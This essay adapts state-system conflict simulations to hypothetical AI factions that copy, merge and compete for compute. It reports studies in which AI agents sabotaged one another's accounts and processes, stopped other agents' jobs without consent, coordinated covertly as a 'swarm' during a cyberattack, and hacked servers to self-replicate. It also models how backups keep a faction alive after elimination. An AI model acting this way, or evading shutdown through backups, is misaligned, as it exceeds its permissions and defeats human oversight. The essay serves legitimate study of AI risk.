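# Adapting state-system simulations to AI factions that copy, merge and act at machine speed

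## How state-system simulations work and what they assume about their actors

A state-system simulation is a computer model in which many state-like actors gather resources, fight and absorb one another by fixed rules. Political scientists use such models to study how many small political units become a few large ones. Europe had about five hundred independent units at the start of the early modern period and some twenty states by the later twentieth century. Europe's consolidation happened only once, but a modeler can rerun a simulation with a different rule for war or taxation and see whether the outcome changes.

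*Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin, 2005) traces state-system simulations back to 1977, when Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka proposed a model of conquest on a grid of hexagons. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended it in 1990, and Lars-Erik Cederman began a new family of models, Geosim, in 1997.

Researchers might use the same simulations to study AI systems that pursue different goals and compete for power, and to see whether one would absorb the rest or they would hold one another in check. The simulations seem well suited to this question, since they start with many competitors and end with many, a few or one. But their rules were written for kingdoms and republics. A kingdom has a location, takes time to raise an army and cannot copy itself. Before trusting a result, a reader has to know which rules depend on those facts and how much those rules affect the outcome.

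### Basic terms

State-system simulations are a type of agent-based model. The programmer writes rules for individual actors, puts many of them in a shared environment, and runs the program step by step to see what pattern emerges. No equation describes the pattern directly. The term "agent" predates today's AI agents, and here it means only a record in the program with a few numbers attached. When a state "decides" to attack, the program has compared two numbers and drawn a third at random. Chance enters at many points, so two runs with identical rules can end differently, and a single run is weak evidence.

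Two outcomes matter most for the question about AI. In a balance of power, several actors survive because none has enough of an advantage over any rival to make an attack attractive. In a hegemony, one actor controls the whole system.

Small changes to the rules can determine whether one state takes all the territory or several survive. *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010) simulates countries fighting over a 60-by-60 grid. When chance alone settles each fight, one country always ends up with all the territory. When military power settles fights, geography begins to matter, because a growing country gains power only up to a certain size. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, started runs with 10, 50 or 100 states on grids of several sizes and stopped each run after 50 steps without fighting or when only one state was left. Most runs ended with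 one state.

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that its owner can copy exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, and thousands can run at once from the same file. Compute means the chips, power and data centers that instances run on. An AI faction is a set of AI instances that act for the same goals and pool their resources against rivals. Such factions are hypothetical, but weights, instances and compute are already common in the AI industry.

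In an adapted simulation, the faction replaces the state. Compute partly replaces land, since it limits how much a faction can support. A faction's weights have no real counterpart in the original, because no one could rebuild a country elsewhere from a file.

### One time step

Cederman's model is a good example because its rules are few and explicit. In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (2001), Cederman wanted to explain the old statistical finding that small wars are common and large ones rare, with frequency falling with size in a regular pattern known as a power law. The revised version appeared as *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003).

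The world in the 2001 working paper is a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 900 squares starts as an independent state with up to four neighbors, to the north, south, east and west. A random 5% of the states begin with 10 units of resources and the rest with nothing, which creates a small minority of would-be conquerors. The program then repeats five phases thousands of times.

Every square first produces the same amount of income. A state that has conquered other squares taxes them from its capital, in full if they are nearby and at a much lower rate if they are far away. Larger states are therefore richer, but a distant conquest adds less income than a near one.

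Next, each state divides its resources among its borders, putting most of them where it faces strong neighbors or fought in the previous step. A war on one border therefore weakens the defense of the others. From here on, what matters is the local balance, which is the force a state has placed against one neighbor divided by the force that neighbor has placed against it, so even a state with large total resources can be weak on a particular border.

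The third phase is the decision to attack. All states leave a neighbor in peace as long as the neighbor does the same, but if either side attacked in the previous step, both fight. A state with no fighting on any border also considers an unprovoked attack. The program picks one of its neighbors at random and checks the local balance of force. The most important number in the model is the superiority threshold, the ratio of force at which an actor becomes likely to attack a rival. Cederman set it at 2.2. The probability of an attack rises from almost zero well below that ratio to near certainty well above it, along a curve so steep that it is nearly a step.

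The attack formula printed in the paper's appendix makes an attack less likely as the attacker's advantage grows, but according to the text it should become more likely. Reversing the sign of the exponent fixes this. The probability of attacking the chosen neighbor is then less than 1% at a ratio of 2.0, exactly 50% at 2.2 and about 99% at 2.4.

In the fourth phase the states fight. The chance of winning also depends on the local balance and is also 50% at a ratio of 2.2, but this curve is much flatter, so luck matters more. The printed formula needs the same repair. An attacker with twice the defender's force wins a given round a little more than a quarter of the time, and one with three times the force wins about 96% of the time. If nobody wins, the battle has a 20% chance of ending in a stalemate and otherwise continues in the next step. An attacker that holds its advantage at exactly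 2.2 has about a five-in-six chance of eventually winning. This version of the model leaves out battle damage, so war harms a state only by taking its territory or leaving its other borders exposed.

Last, the program redraws the map. Each battle is over one square. If the losing square was an independent state, it becomes a province of the winner. If it was a province of a larger state, that state loses it. If it was the capital of a larger state, the whole state collapses. Conquest changes only who controls a square, which never disappears and keeps producing.

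States that win grow richer, which gives them an advantage over more of their neighbors, and the number of states falls. Poor returns from distant provinces and the presence of other strong states slow this process. Fighting stops when no state has the advantage it needs to attack a neighbor. It can start again because the attack rule includes an element of chance, and an unlikely attack can set off a new round of conquest. The model has no alliances, so the balance of power arises from many separate stand-offs, without weak states coordinating against strong ones.

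### The sample run

In the run that Cederman describes in detail, the 900 squares had become 66 states by step 500 and six by step 10,000.

Cederman changed the rules at step 500 by introducing a military innovation that favors the attacker, so these figures do not show one long decline under constant rules. Adopting the innovation cuts a state's superiority threshold by 10%, from 2.2 to about 2, and shifts the curve for winning battles by the same amount. Each state adopts it with a probability of 0.001 per step, so half of the states would have it after roughly 700 steps, and nearly all of them long before the end of the run.

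The effect came in bursts. By step 760 a number of states had the new technique, but no state had conquered any territory. One state without the technique was surrounded by states that had it. Fighting broke out at step 770 and wiped out that state and one of its neighbors, while some larger states that had not yet adopted the technique joined in and gained land. Then the system went quiet again. There were about twenty wars up to step 10,000. Cederman measured their size by counting each pair of states at war for one step as one unit. Many wars measured below 10, while three measured above 300, the largest at 881.

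The original rules produced the 66 states, but the drop to six also involved a shift toward the offense. The run does not separate the effect of that shift from what another 9,500 steps might have done without it. The 66 also depend partly on the threshold, which Cederman chose so that enough states would remain for the second stage. Anyone who cites the run as evidence that competition among AI factions would end with a handful of survivors is therefore also relying on a particular assumption about how technology changes along the way.

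Cederman repeated the second stage 30 times for each of three sizes of innovation, with cuts of 5%, 10% and 15%. Every repetition started from the same 66 states, but the maps still differed widely at step 10,000. The regularity in the sizes of wars was more stable than the map, although big wars made up a greater share of the total when innovations were larger. Such a model can therefore support claims about the pattern over many runs, but it is little help in predicting which state wins.

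### Tribute instead of conquest

*A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) simulates how large actors can form from small ones through commitment rather than conquest. Ten actors sit on a ring, each with a starting wealth of between 300 and 500. Each year three randomly chosen actors may demand tribute from a neighbor, which then either pays 250 (or all it has, if that is less) or fights. In a fight each side loses an amount equal to 25% of the other side's wealth, so when an actor with 400 fights one with 300, they end up with 325 and 200. No actor takes territory, and all ten exist to the end. Paying tribute, receiving it or fighting on the same side raises two actors' commitment to each other by ten percentage points, and fighting on opposite sides lowers it. Committed actors join each other's wars, and an actor can demand tribute from beyond its immediate neighbors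 if everyone in between joins in. Over 1,000 years the actors tend to form clusters, most of which have one strong member that collects tribute from the rest and protects them. Of the fourteen actors that grew rich in five runs, half had started with below-average wealth, so early wealth did not predict success. In one run the richest actor lost most of its wealth because weak partners had dragged it into their wars. Axelrod also tried a version in which every actor can reach every other, as naval powers can, and there a single powerful actor tended to dominate.

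### Five assumptions about the actors

Cederman's model makes five assumptions that fit states reasonably well but may not fit AI factions. It assumes that the population of basic units is fixed, that these units sit on a territorial map, that states mobilize slowly, that a winner gets less out of what it absorbs than the loser did, and that a state neither splits nor joins another of its own accord.

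Modelers have already loosened some of these assumptions, which they found too strict for modeling states, and they have loosened the last one most. Cederman notes that other versions of the framework include secession and voluntary unification. His *The Co-Evolution of States and Nations* describes one that adds nationalist movements, which can break a state apart, unite several states or claim land across a border. In its preliminary results, conflict was generally lower where states had assimilated their populations early, but some of those cases produced extreme levels of conflict because unification upset the balance of power. In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, the actors are hierarchies of villages that grow and shrink through conquest, secession and internal reorganization.

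Cederman and Girardin also loosened the limits on mobilization and absorption, in a model built to explain how rulers came to govern their provinces without feudal middlemen. A state in this model counts all its resources when it compares itself with a neighbor, rather than dividing them among its borders, and there are no drawn-out battles. Conquest always succeeds and uses up no resources. The winner absorbs the entire losing state, including its internal hierarchy, whereas in the earlier Geosim models it takes one province at a time. Distance still reduces what the capital can collect, but its effect weakens during the run to represent better communications. Over 1,000 steps, the distance at which the capital can collect only half of the normal tax grows from 3 squares to 10.

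Axelrod's naval variant does without a map, but other work has added more geography. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* divides Africa and Eurasia into rectangular regions of about 25,000 square kilometers, each with a fixed type of land and links to neighboring regions. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* uses data on terrain, climate and farm productivity to examine why China became a large state early while Europe stayed divided. Geography is central to those questions, so a modeler of AI factions will find little to borrow from this work.

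Neither Cederman nor Axelrod relaxed the assumption of a fixed population. Cederman and Girardin describe the Geosim models as starting from "fixed and indivisible primitive agents", comparable to villages or counties. When a province secedes or two states unite in such a model, control of the squares changes, but the grid still holds 900 of them. No rule lets an actor create another like itself. This is probably the most serious gap for AI factions, since a file of weights is easy to copy.

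| Assumption | Rule in Cederman's model that carries it | Question to ask of AI factions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | The grid has 900 squares throughout; conquest changes who controls a square, never how many there are | How fast can a faction add instances, and at what point does it run out of compute? |
| Territorial map | A square touches at most four others, and a state can attack only across a shared border | Which rivals can a faction reach, and through what kind of access? |
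| Slow mobilization | Forces follow the previous step's fighting; a state starts a new war only when all its borders are quiet; each state adopts an innovation with a probability of 0.001 per step | How much can a faction grow or do before its rivals notice and respond? |
| Lossy absorption | A capital taxes nearby provinces in full and distant ones at a much lower rate | What share of a defeated rival's compute, weights and other assets can the winner use? |
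| Indivisible actors | Conquest is the only event that changes a border; no state splits or unites by choice | Can instances of one faction come to pursue different goals, and can two factions agree to become one? |

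## Deciding what counts as one AI faction

On Cederman's grid, the squares and their capitals define the actors. AI systems have no such grid, and a list of running software does not show which instances share goals and pool their resources. The modeler has to decide which instances to count as one faction, and that decision determines how many actors the simulation has and how strong each one is.

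### Four candidate units

Suppose one firm runs 5,000 instances of model A and 2,000 of model B, while a second firm runs 3,000 instances of model C. Suppose also that every instance adds the same amount of power, that each actor compares its total strength with a rival's, and that the superiority threshold is Cederman's 2.2.

| Unit | Number of actors | Largest ratio of strength | Likely first move |
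|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 10,000 | 1.0 | None, because all actors are equal |
| All instances of one set of weights | 3 | 2.5 (A against B) | Model A attacks model B, which belongs to the same firm |
| Everything one firm directs | 2 | 2.3 (first firm against second) | The first firm attacks the second |
| All systems with compatible goals | Anywhere from 1 to 10,000 | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals |

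An instance, or single running copy, is the easiest unit to count but a poor match for a state. It often exists only for one task, and it owns none of the compute it runs on.

A set of weights is an attractive unit because it is a definite file, but further training changes the file. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) lists nine degrees of sameness between AI systems, from copies that match bit for bit to systems with different architectures. The degrees in between include copies with the same weights but separate memories, and weights that share an ancestor in training. A modeler who counts by weights has to decide where on that list two systems stop being one actor.

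The owner can give orders to all its instances and switch them off, whichever model they run. But two models with the same owner may behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Anthropic's four most capable models in the test all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. These figures describe how the models play games, and models that play differently can still carry out the same owner's orders.

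Grouping systems by compatible goals fits the definition of a faction best, but goals are the hardest of these properties to observe, so the modeler needs a test based on behavior.

### Axelrod's test for a new actor

Axelrod needed such a test for his tribute model, to tell when a cluster of small actors had become one large actor. He took his criteria largely from the way international law and practice treat new states. The first is effective control over subordinates, who rarely rebel and have no foreign policy of their own. The second is collective action, in which the strong protect the weak and all follow the same policy toward outsiders. The third is recognition by others. His example is the thirteen American colonies, which became one actor when a central government barred them from making their own treaties, took charge of war and peace, and won recognition from France and Britain.

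All three criteria also apply to copies of an AI model. Control fails if some instances sabotage others or make their own deals with a rival. Collective action requires instances to give up compute or drop their own tasks when another part of the faction is in danger. Recognition depends on rivals, who treat the copies as one actor if they hold all of them to one copy's promise.

Rivals may not recognize that copies obeying one command are a single faction. If 500 agents work together but appear separate, rivals will count 500 weak actors and see no reason to combine against them. A state can hardly hide its size in this way, so the original models let every actor see its neighbors' strength. An adapted model may need to track both each faction's actual strength and the strength that rivals attribute to it.

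### The case for treating copies as one

Copies could meet Axelrod's criteria more easily than people do, because they can start out with the same goals. Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that coordination costs limit how large companies can grow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A larger company spreads its fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number and eventually cancels the savings. Much of this cost arises because people want different things, so companies have to monitor their staff, and employees keep useful information to themselves. Dai argues that almost all of these costs would disappear if the workers were all AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, and that the company could then grow much larger. Dai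 thinks some countries might have copies of one system run their whole economy and outcompete the countries that refused.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a process that could keep copies alike over time. A central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and later reabsorbs what they have learned, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. The boundary between instances blurs, and no employee pursues aims other than the firm's. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way. He also doubts that one firm must end up with the whole economy, because internal planning needs an outside measure of success, such as profit. In a simulation, reabsorption would be a rule that reduces the drift between copies at every step.

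Ngo agrees that developers will have strong reasons to make many copies of an AGI and let them interact. He calls the result a collective AGI, but expects it to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AGI of equal intelligence, since its members may have different goals. Competition among the members could also push the group toward dangerous behavior that none of them would choose alone.

Dai's argument concerns costs caused by clashing values. Copies with identical values would still have to divide up work, find out which of them knows what, and notice when nobody is doing a task. Easier communication does not necessarily favor one large firm over several separate ones, because it lowers the cost of deals between firms as well as the cost of running a large one.

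### How copies come apart

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes five layers at which a long-running agent can change: pretraining, post-training for alignment, self-description, memory, and later adjustments to its weights. Two instances of the same file share the results of pretraining and post-training. After that, each can develop its own memory and self-description, and further training can make their weights differ.

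The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* asks why AI minds would stay separate if they could pass on skills like files. One reader replied that if instances update their weights separately, they may no longer be compatible enough to exchange what they learn. Another pointed out that copying text between instances works only until the receiver's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is full.

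Giving copies different instructions can make them rivals within hours. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three instances of the same Claude model that were each asked to rewrite one program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Over four hours they began treating one another as saboteurs, locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. Mythos 5 instances reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Although their weights were identical, the instances in a run met neither Axelrod's standard of control nor his standard of collective action until they reached a truce.

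Copies can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and distributed the facts so that the evidence known to all four favored the worse one. Groups of Mythos 5 instances picked the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts picked it almost every time.

Philosophers who ask whether AI systems have welfare must also decide what counts as one AI. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews proposals that identify an AI with the instance, the model, or the persona (the character that training brings out, such as a helpful assistant). These proposals concern who could be harmed, not who would fight on the same side. But the review also cites Douglas and colleagues, who found that how people describe a model's identity to it can change its behavior.

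Telling models that they are playing against themselves does not reliably make them cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each player could contribute up to 10 points per round to a common pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, but both gained if both contributed equally. The researchers falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, being told this cut GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points per round. When GPT-4o had selfish instructions and its opponent, Claude Sonnet 4, had neutral ones, both gave over two points more. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, the first effect shrank to half a point and the second reversed.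 Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but a modeler should not assume that copies favor one another just because they recognize one another.

Being identical can make it harder for copies to coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between one service with room for six jobs and another with room for two. If all nine picked the larger service, they would complete only six of the eight possible jobs. If each chose at random with the same odds, they would complete at most 7.4 on average. The agents did better when each received a different random number than when they all received the same one. To divide up work, copies need something that differs between them, such as a number, a role or an order from a leader.

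### Two experiments on teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents behaves like the model it runs on. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model and working toward the same goals. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit.

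The researchers ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and at most 5 for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models.

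Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to repair it when they did notice. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, and adjusting statistically for these three behaviors cut the difference to 4. The same behaviors explained less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most effective change was having the manager write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file.

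These teams settled on a different balance between safety and cost than the same model chose alone, even though they were not disobedient and no member had a rival goal. A modeler therefore cannot infer a faction's aims from tests of one instance. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and coders in the basic team could not message each other, so the difference may be larger or smaller in other systems.

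*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. The users' requests competed for a shared resource, and the comparison covered 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. The gap was smaller when agents shared a queue for software changes, where teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%.

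As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. When agents placed group orders, they nearly always sent the crucial request to the agent that checked out, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases.

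Adding a leader removed much of the loss here too. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Organization could make these groups act as one, although shared weights did not. Both studies used office and software tasks, so they don't directly measure how instances would hold together against an enemy.

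They do give a reason to discount the strength of large factions. In the example of the two firms, the larger is 2.3 times as strong as the smaller only if both use their instances equally well. If the larger firm loses 6% more of its strength to poor coordination than the smaller one, the ratio falls below 2.2 and an attack becomes unlikely.

Instances can also cooperate without being asked to. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a cyberattack in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found a way to communicate, shared methods and began calling themselves a swarm. A faction can therefore form inside a firm against the firm's wishes, so permanently defining factions by owner is no safer than defining them by weights.

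### A rule for splitting

A reasonable starting point is to treat everything under one owner's direction as one faction and divide it into blocks of instances that share weights, instructions and memory. Ownership sets the initial boundary because the owner controls the compute and issues the instructions, and the experiments suggest that instructions and organization matter more than shared weights. Dividing the faction into blocks lets that boundary move during a run.

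A block should become a new faction when it meets Axelrod's criteria: it no longer obeys the rest, its instances act together, and rivals deal with it separately. It must also be able to keep itself running, which takes its own copy of the weights and access to compute that its former owner cannot switch off. An instance that only schedules jobs, and depends on other instances for everything else, cannot become a rival whatever its goals. The more specialized the copies are, the larger a block has to be to survive alone.

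For a block that could survive, the chance of a split in one time step can be written as

h = g × (1 − r)

Here g is the chance in each step that the block's goals come to conflict with those of the rest of the faction, and r is the share of such conflicts that end in reconciliation, by truce, reabsorption or restoration of the original weights. If g is 1%, a block splits off on average once in 5,000 steps when r is 98%, and once in 200 steps when r is 50%.

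The 98% matches the rate of truces between Mythos 5 instances in Anthropic's experiment, but it is probably too high for rival factions, because the agents in the experiment often asked a human to intervene and none could have left with its own compute. The researchers also assigned the conflicting goals, so the experiment can't be used to estimate g. To do that, researchers could start identical copies, give them separate memories and tasks for several weeks, and bring them back at intervals to a joint project that requires each copy to give something up. The share that refuse, withhold information or deal with outsiders would give the rate. Repeating the test with shared memory, or with further training of the weights, would show which kind of change makes copies diverge and how much regular synchronization helps.

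A modeler who wants splits to depend on past events can borrow Axelrod's commitment scores. His actors start at zero, but blocks of copies would start at 100%. Each clash between two blocks would lower their score by ten points, and each act of help would raise it by ten, as in his model. Axelrod suggests 50% as the level at which actors form a cluster, so two blocks would split once their score fell below 50%, which would take six more clashes than acts of help.

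It also matters whether blocks leave independently. If a faction has 100 blocks and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving per step, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one leaves in a given step. But copies often react alike, and Anderson warns that many instances could suddenly go wrong together because they met the same trigger. If all 100 blocks changed goals in the same step and still acted together, the faction would become a different actor with the same strength rather than split. The model should therefore include both independent departures and shared shocks that hit every block running the same weights.

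Hegemony is less likely when blocks can leave independently, because a faction with more blocks has more chances to lose one. In the example, if the 2,000 instances of model B break away, the first firm can no longer expect to attack the second, because 5,000 against 3,000 is a ratio of only 1.7. Whether such losses stop a leading faction depends on how quickly it can replace the lost instances with new copies.

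## Replacing a fixed population with copies limited by compute

A country that wants more soldiers or workers has to find them among people already alive, and raising new ones takes about two decades. Cederman's fixed grid suits states with this constraint. Copying an AI's weights is easy, so an AI faction can start another instance whenever it has a free machine. Its size therefore depends on its compute rather than on the supply of people.

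A modeler should therefore let the number of instances change quickly and treat the stock of chips much as Cederman treats land.

### The growth rule

Ecologists use the logistic equation for a population that grows into a limited space, and it also works for copies:

dN/dt = rN(1 − total/K)

N is the number of instances one faction is running, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. The copying rate is r (unrelated to the r in the rule for splitting), total is the number of instances all factions are running together, and K is the number the available compute can run. While most machines are free, the bracket is close to 1 and the faction grows exponentially. When total reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops.

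The population N should include only running instances. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which copying weights or acquiring a machine adds to the population only when it results in another active system that can help add more.

Suppose two factions start with 100 instances each, one doubling every 6 hours and the other every 8, and the compute can run 100,000 instances in total. If both grow freely until they reach that limit, they have 100 × 2^(t/6) and 100 × 2^(t/8) instances after t hours. They reach the limit in about 58 hours, when the faster-growing faction has about 84% of the instances.

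In the equation itself, growth slows as machines become scarce. The room is only half full after 58 hours and takes about 100 hours to become 99% full. The final split is still 84 to 16, because scarcity slows both factions by the same proportion.

| Instances the compute can run | Hours to fill, growing freely | Final share of the faster faction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 58 | 84% |
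| 1,000,000 | 79 | 91% |

Spare compute favors the faster copier because it leaves more time for the gap to widen. A head start would help the slower faction, which would draw level at 100,000 if it began with about 470 instances instead of 100. The gap also becomes dangerous long before compute runs out. With free growth, the faster faction passes Cederman's superiority threshold of 2.2 after about 27 hours, when the two factions together occupy less than 4% of capacity.

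### Shared and separate compute

The 84% depends on both factions drawing on one pool of machines, as they might if they rented from the same cloud provider. If each faction instead owned a data center with room for 50,000 instances, both would end with 50,000, and the faster copier would only fill its data center sooner. An adapted model needs a separate K for the hardware each faction owns and a shared K for the hardware any faction can rent. If one faction's instances need more compute than the other's, the model should also measure each K in chips rather than instances.

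Once the room is full, a faction can grow only by adding new hardware or taking a rival's.

The equation also leaves out losses. Instances crash, budgets run out and owners shut instances down, so a more realistic rule subtracts a loss mN, where m is the share of instances lost per unit of time. With this loss included, the split between factions on a shared pool is no longer stable. Every lost instance frees a place, and the faster copier fills more than its share of the free places. If both factions lose 1% of their instances a day, the slower one shrinks by half roughly every nine to ten months and eventually disappears without anyone attacking it.

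Evidence from nature suggests that the fastest copier need not take everything. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge pointed out that many kinds of plankton survive even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean. Millidge's explanations include diminishing returns and finite energy, which prevent any one species from being best at everything. Other species also benefit from specializing in countering the most common one.

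A modeler can represent that last effect by making a faction's loss rate rise with its share. If the rate is proportional to one plus the share, a faction with a 100% share loses instances at twice the rate of a tiny one, and the example settles at about 71 to 29. It is an open question whether AI factions would specialize against a leader in this way, and plankton are only an analogy.

Competition near the limit may also be less orderly than the equation implies. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines agents that decide independently whether to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. When the resource was scarce, greater model diversity and reinforcement learning made overload more common, while agents forming tribes made it less common. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse depended on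 the ratio of capacity to population. A simulation could represent overload by making some compute unusable whenever demand exceeds K.

### Groups too small to grow

In the logistic equation, even a single instance can multiply. That is reasonable for a faction with machines of its own, but a group that has to break into other people's computers may be too small to replace its losses. Crawley and Tanaka model this case. In their equation, the population changes in proportion to

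κp(N) − μ

where p(N) is the chance that N instances working together succeed in an attempt to add more, κ is the number of new instances per existing one after a success, and μ is the share lost during the attempt. Growth requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ. If collaboration raises p, there is a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it expands, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

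In Crawley and Tanaka's main illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs a 20% success rate to grow. Collaboration helps only slightly: each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 0.976. The group therefore reaches the 20% threshold at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of 1,000 would shrink too. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

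Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes that compute is not scarce. Multiplying κ by the logistic bracket, 1 − total/K, removes that assumption. When the total is half of K, growth requires a success rate of 40% instead of 20%, and the critical size rises from 463 to about 1.7 million. A threshold this sensitive is useless as a forecast until someone measures how success rises with group size. They call the model a toy theory and do not say that any current population is near such a threshold.

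### Elimination and backups

In Cederman's model, a state collapses when its capital falls. If an attacker destroys an AI faction's main data center, the faction loses compute and running instances, but it can return as long as one copy of its weights survives and someone can run it.

The model has to track stored copies separately from running instances. A faction with no running instances but at least one stored copy is dormant. It has no power, cannot attack or defend, and may be invisible to its rivals. The program should delete the faction only when its last stored copy is gone, or when nobody who holds a copy could or would ever run it.

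If a faction has B backups and an attacker has a chance q of finding and destroying each one, the chance of losing them all is

s + (1 − s) × q^B

where s is the chance of a failure that hits every copy at once. With q at 80% and s at zero, five backups leave a 33% chance of elimination and twenty leave about 1%. With s at 5%, twenty backups still leave about 6%, and no number of further copies can bring the risk below 5%.

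*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems that compete for computational resources, and shared failures are central to the model. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single shock can disable many of them at once. Humans do much of the work of restoring them, and this limited help is spread more thinly as the AI population grows.

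A dormant copy is a file that cannot start itself, so a person, an ally or another running system has to load it onto a machine. The simplest rule gives each dormant faction a fixed chance of restarting per step. At 1%, a faction stays dormant for 100 steps on average. To follow Lo and Zhao, the modeler would lower that chance when many factions need the same helpers. The chance should be zero if the people who hold the copies refuse to run them.

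Published weights complicate the count. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so thousands of strangers may hold copies, and no attacker could delete them all. But these strangers would normally run the model for their own purposes. A copy is a backup for the faction only if whoever restarts it would let it work for the faction's goals.

Restarting also does little for a faction's power. A restarted copy can't grow if other factions are already using all the compute, and its rivals may have trained better models while it was in storage. A simulation that makes it easy to restart from backups will therefore show many survivors even when one faction controls nearly everything. The effective number of factions, which is one divided by the sum of squared power shares, avoids this problem. With shares of 84% and 16% it is about 1.4, and adding a hundred dormant factions does not change it.

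### Evidence that models can copy themselves

A company with its own data centers can start more instances itself, so the growth rule does not depend on self-replication. Self-replication matters for instances that break away from their owner or never had compute of their own.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, May 2026) reports more than 1,000 test runs of the whole process. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

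| Model | Runs without refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model. The rates also leave out refusals, which were frequent for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and, with those included, succeeded in only 15%.

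Copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt and without human help. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. But such chains were unreliable. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each stage allowed only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

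The targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, no active defenses and suitable chips, and the prompt told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such machines on the internet, which they did not test.

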